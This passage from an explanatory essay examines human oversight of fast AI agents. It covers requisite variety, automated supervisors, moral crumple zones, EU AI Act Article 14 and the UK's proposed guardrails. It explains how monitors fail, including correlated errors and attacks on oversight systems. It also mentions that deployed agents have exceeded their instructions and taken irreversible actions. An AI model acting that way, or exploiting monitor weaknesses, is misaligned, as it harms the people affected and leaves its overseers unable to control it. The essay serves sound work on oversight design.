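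People can also make each response go further. Telukunta and colleagues express the requirement as an inequality:

human variety × amplification ≥ agents' variety at its peak

Amplification comes from tools and rules that extend the effect of a human decision. Counting decisions instead of kinds of behaviour gives a rough illustration. An operator who makes 12 decisions an hour can cover the manager's 360 only if each one settles, on average, 30 of the manager's. For example, a single decision to ban the deletion of customer records, enforced by software, settles every attempted deletion.

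Telukunta and colleagues want organisations to use the inequality to test whether oversight is adequate. The test could work for a manager with three possible actions. It is much harder to apply to an agent that writes letters or code, because nobody can list everything the agent might do. Telukunta and colleagues also stress that no set of tests can cover every situation such agents meet.

Ashby's law shows the weakness of relying on a stop button. An operator with no other control can respond to a fault only by stopping the manager, which is the wrong response when the service is short of servers.

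### Automated supervisors

A supervisory program can monitor a fast agent on behalf of a slower person. It might inspect every action within milliseconds, block the dangerous ones, and send the person a few difficult cases or an hourly summary. This gives the person more time and fewer decisions, and provides some of the amplification that Telukunta and colleagues call for.

The supervisor also needs oversight. It can miss harmful actions, block useful ones or leave important facts out of its summaries. A second supervisor helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Two supervisors that each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions will together miss 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but still 10 per cent if they share a model and miss the same actions. Telukunta and colleagues warn about such correlated failures among agents with a shared model. Gaube and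 colleagues point out that attackers can also target the oversight system.

Each added supervisor also needs oversight, but people don't have to review its every action. They can test it with planted errors, compare its summaries with independent records and restrict its power to change its own rules. A supervisor with a narrow job is easier to test than the agent below it. If it becomes as complicated as that agent, people face the original oversight problem again and are further from the facts.

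### Blame without power

An organisation may keep a person in a loop so that there is somebody to hold responsible. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can become symbolic, and cite M. C. Elish on how blame can shift from designers and organisations to individual overseers. Elish's term is *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

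Investigators can use the five conditions to check for this. In the server example, the operator did not choose the unread address, the manager's speed, the rule about the director or the switch that missed a second copy. Only the mistake about planned maintenance was the operator's own, and a confusing display could have caused it. Investigators who asked only who was on call would blame the operator in all five cases.

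The argument for slow control calls for caution because it moves responsibility to the people who set goals and limits, who may not be the people an organisation names as overseers. For example, an on-call operator named as the overseer doesn't govern the slow variables if they can't change the limits.

Baum and colleagues offer a partial reply by separating answerability from blame. People are answerable when they owe an explanation to someone with a right to ask for one, such as a student whose supervision meetings the secretary agent kept declining. The group leader owes that student an answer even if her instructions were as good as anyone could expect. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify what happened nor give a good excuse. The agent's supplier may also owe an answer, but that doesn't reduce the group leader's responsibility to give one.

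Their distinction would protect an operator who had no chance to act, provided that employers and courts observed it. In practice, having to explain a disaster in public may feel little different from being blamed for it. It would be safer to check that people can stop a loop before making them responsible for stopping it.

### What the law asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Baum and colleagues quote its requirement that overseers be able to "intervene in the operation of the high-risk AI system" or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

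Lawmakers have postponed these duties, among others. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, who cite an announcement by the Council of the EU on 29 June 2026.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, reports Andy Burnham's call on 30 November for countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham wants the G20 to adopt four principles he calls guardrails during Britain's presidency in 2027. One is that AI does what people want, and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The others concern openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. Unlike the EU's rules, this political proposal places no legal duty on companies.

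| Condition | Article 14 | UK proposal |
|---|---|---|
| See | Overseers can "duly monitor" the system and detect anomalies | People can tell when AI is going wrong |
| Understand | Overseers understand the system's capacities and limits, and can interpret its output | Developers are open about risks, and independent experts check how they manage them |
| Time | No response time | No response time |
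| Authority | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or to override its output | People can step in |
| Effect | Overseers can reverse an output, or halt the system in a safe state | AI does what people want |

Neither text sets a time within which a person must be able to intervene. Article 14 comes closer, because a safe state has to last while people decide what to do next, and because oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator could reasonably infer that a stop button is inadequate if the overseer usually reaches it too late, but a company could argue that having the button is enough to comply. A clearer rule would require the company to state how soon the system can cause irreversible harm, and to show either that nearly all human responses are faster or that an automatic limit prevents the harm until a person can respond.

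The UK announcement does mention a time limit, but it is for reporting serious cyber attacks, which a planned law would require organisations to do within 24 hours. Burnham's main concern about speed is the pace of AI development, and the possibility that AI systems will soon improve themselves without human direction. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. If people can't rely on the fast loop to behave safely between their decisions, they have a weaker claim to control it from above.

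The meaning of "always" in Burnham's principle also depends on what counts as control. If a person must be able to stop each action, a car's automatic emergency brake already violates the principle. Setting and revising the limits within which the brake acts can satisfy it, but only if we accept that slow control is enough.

Courts and regulators usually respond even more slowly than operators. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) object that the law deals with agents' conduct afterwards, through processes unconnected to the software. They propose an architecture in which software checks each action against legal terms before allowing it. Lawyers would write and revise those terms, and the checks would run at the agent's speed. Somebody would still have to turn duties such as "take reasonable care" into something software can apply. *Law at the Speed of AI* also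 lists empirical validation among its open questions.

They also argue that existing law may require more than having a person standing by. Deployed agents are known to have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions, so a company can't treat such harm as unforeseeable merely because it didn't predict the details. In their view, a responsible director could not approve such an agent without measures to limit its authority and let people revoke it. By the same reasoning, a court could ask how long revocation takes and how much harm the agent can do in the meantime.
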